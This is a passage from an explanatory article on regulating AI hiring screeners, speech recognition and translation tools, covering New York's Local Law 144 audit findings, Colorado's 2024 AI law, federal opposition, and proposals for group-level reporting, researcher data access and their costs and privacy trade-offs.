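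The New York State comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. The city agency responsible for the law had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A full investigation might not confirm all of them, but the difference suggests that the agency missed much of the noncompliance.

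The agency had also relied heavily on complaints but received only two about these tools in about two years. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know is being used, and those who tried to complain might not have reached the right office. When the auditors called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, staff misdirected about three-quarters of the calls.

### Colorado's law and federal opposition

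Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering AI used for important decisions in areas including employment, health care and legal services. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess a system's effects each year and tell people when using it. A person who received an unfavorable decision would have been entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, a human review.

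The 2024 law would have gone further than New York's by including limited proficiency in English among its protected traits. A hospital that used AI to help decide who got treatment would have had to consider patients who wrote in second-language English. A native speaker of an English dialect would still have needed to show a link to another protected trait, such as race. The law also didn't require separate figures for each job, so a yearly assessment could have used figures pooled across jobs.

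Colorado's 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30 after objections from technology companies and Governor Jared Polis. Debate over narrowing or replacing it continued into 2026. The 2024 text therefore shows what a state could require, but Colorado's current requirements may differ.

The federal government has also opposed Colorado's law. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled it out, arguing that it could force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

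An executive order can't repeal a state law. Blocking one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Earlier in 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposed moratorium from a budget bill.

The order's argument about false answers is strongest against rules that require equal results regardless of the facts. A duty to measure results doesn't require a company to change any of its model's answers. But a company that finds a gap between groups may still feel pressure to remove it, as critics of disparate-impact liability argue.

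### Proposals for reporting and access

The simplest proposal is to make providers report performance for each group. A screening company would report each group's selection rate for each position, and a speech recognition company would report word error rates for the main accents and dialects where it sells its software. This would reveal both kinds of failure if the rule included dialect speakers as a group. A provider could pay volunteers to record speech or write questions instead of guessing which of its users speak a dialect.

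Employers don't always need records of past applicants to audit a screener. Auditors can use an employer's own job descriptions to build paired résumés of the kind Castleman and colleagues designed, and can generate new ones that no model has seen in training. These pairs test whether a screener picks the better applicant, which Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to check. They don't show who was rejected in practice, so they can supplement selection rates but not replace them.

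Researchers could find more of these harms if companies had to give them access to real data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider a rule like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms with at least 45 million EU users share some data with researchers. They also want government agencies to use their powers to obtain hiring vendors' records and to track how many employers depend on the same vendor. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms, so a flaw in one vendor's software could affect applicants to many large companies. An employer that audited only its own hiring would not be able to identify applicants whom the software had rejected everywhere.

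Legislators could set language-access standards that a system must meet before hospital or court staff may rely on it. A court would need error rates for each language in both directions, since a model may translate from a language better than into it. If the software failed in Pashto, the court would have to provide an interpreter for Pashto speakers, even if the average across languages was good. If the standard also covered English dialects, a hospital would have to test its chatbot on the dialects that local patients speak.

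Before buying a system, agencies could also consult the people it is likely to affect. The interviews at Stanford identified groups at risk that standard audits might have missed, and dialect speakers could tell a hospital which everyday phrases its chatbot should understand. Consultation is unlikely to reveal a gap between groups that is hidden by pooled figures, because applicants see only their own results.

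Incident reporting can also miss harms that are hard to recognize in individual cases. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A translator can report that software changed a pronoun in a witness statement, but an applicant who gets a form letter has nothing specific to report, and even a vendor may not recognize thousands of ordinary rejections as an incident. For dialects, reports would be most useful if companies had to accept them from users and publish how many concerned each language or dialect.

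### Cost, privacy and empty reassurance

Companies object that testing is expensive, especially for small firms. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The cost varies greatly with the test. Harvey and colleagues found dialect errors in Amazon's assistant with only 720 prompts, and a screening company that already stores its recommendations can calculate selection rates for each position with little extra work. Recording speakers of many dialects costs far more. A vendor can spread that cost over all its clients, but each client needs separate results for the tools it uses and the jobs it fills.

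Detailed reporting also creates a privacy problem. If only three Native Americans applied for a job, publishing that group's selection rate could reveal whether a particular person was selected. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and a regulator could set a similar minimum for publication. It could also receive the full figures in confidence while the public saw only a summary. A data breach could still expose the full figures, so the regulator would need strict security and a reason to collect each item.

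A third objection is that an audit can make a bad system look safe. An employer in New York can truthfully say that its screener had an independent audit, even if the audit pooled the employer's results with those of other employers and used a cutoff that no recruiter uses. Such an audit may be worse than none if it persuades an applicant or a judge that someone has checked for discrimination.

Supporters of audits can answer that the problem is what the law requires auditors to calculate. A city could require auditors to report results at the employer's actual cutoff, the number of positions that failed, and the groups that nobody tested. It could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a screening tool, so that an employer's silence would no longer be ambiguous. These changes would make it harder to present a weak audit as a clean result, but would also give employers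 more reason to argue that their tools are exempt. The city would therefore have to inspect employers itself instead of waiting for complaints.
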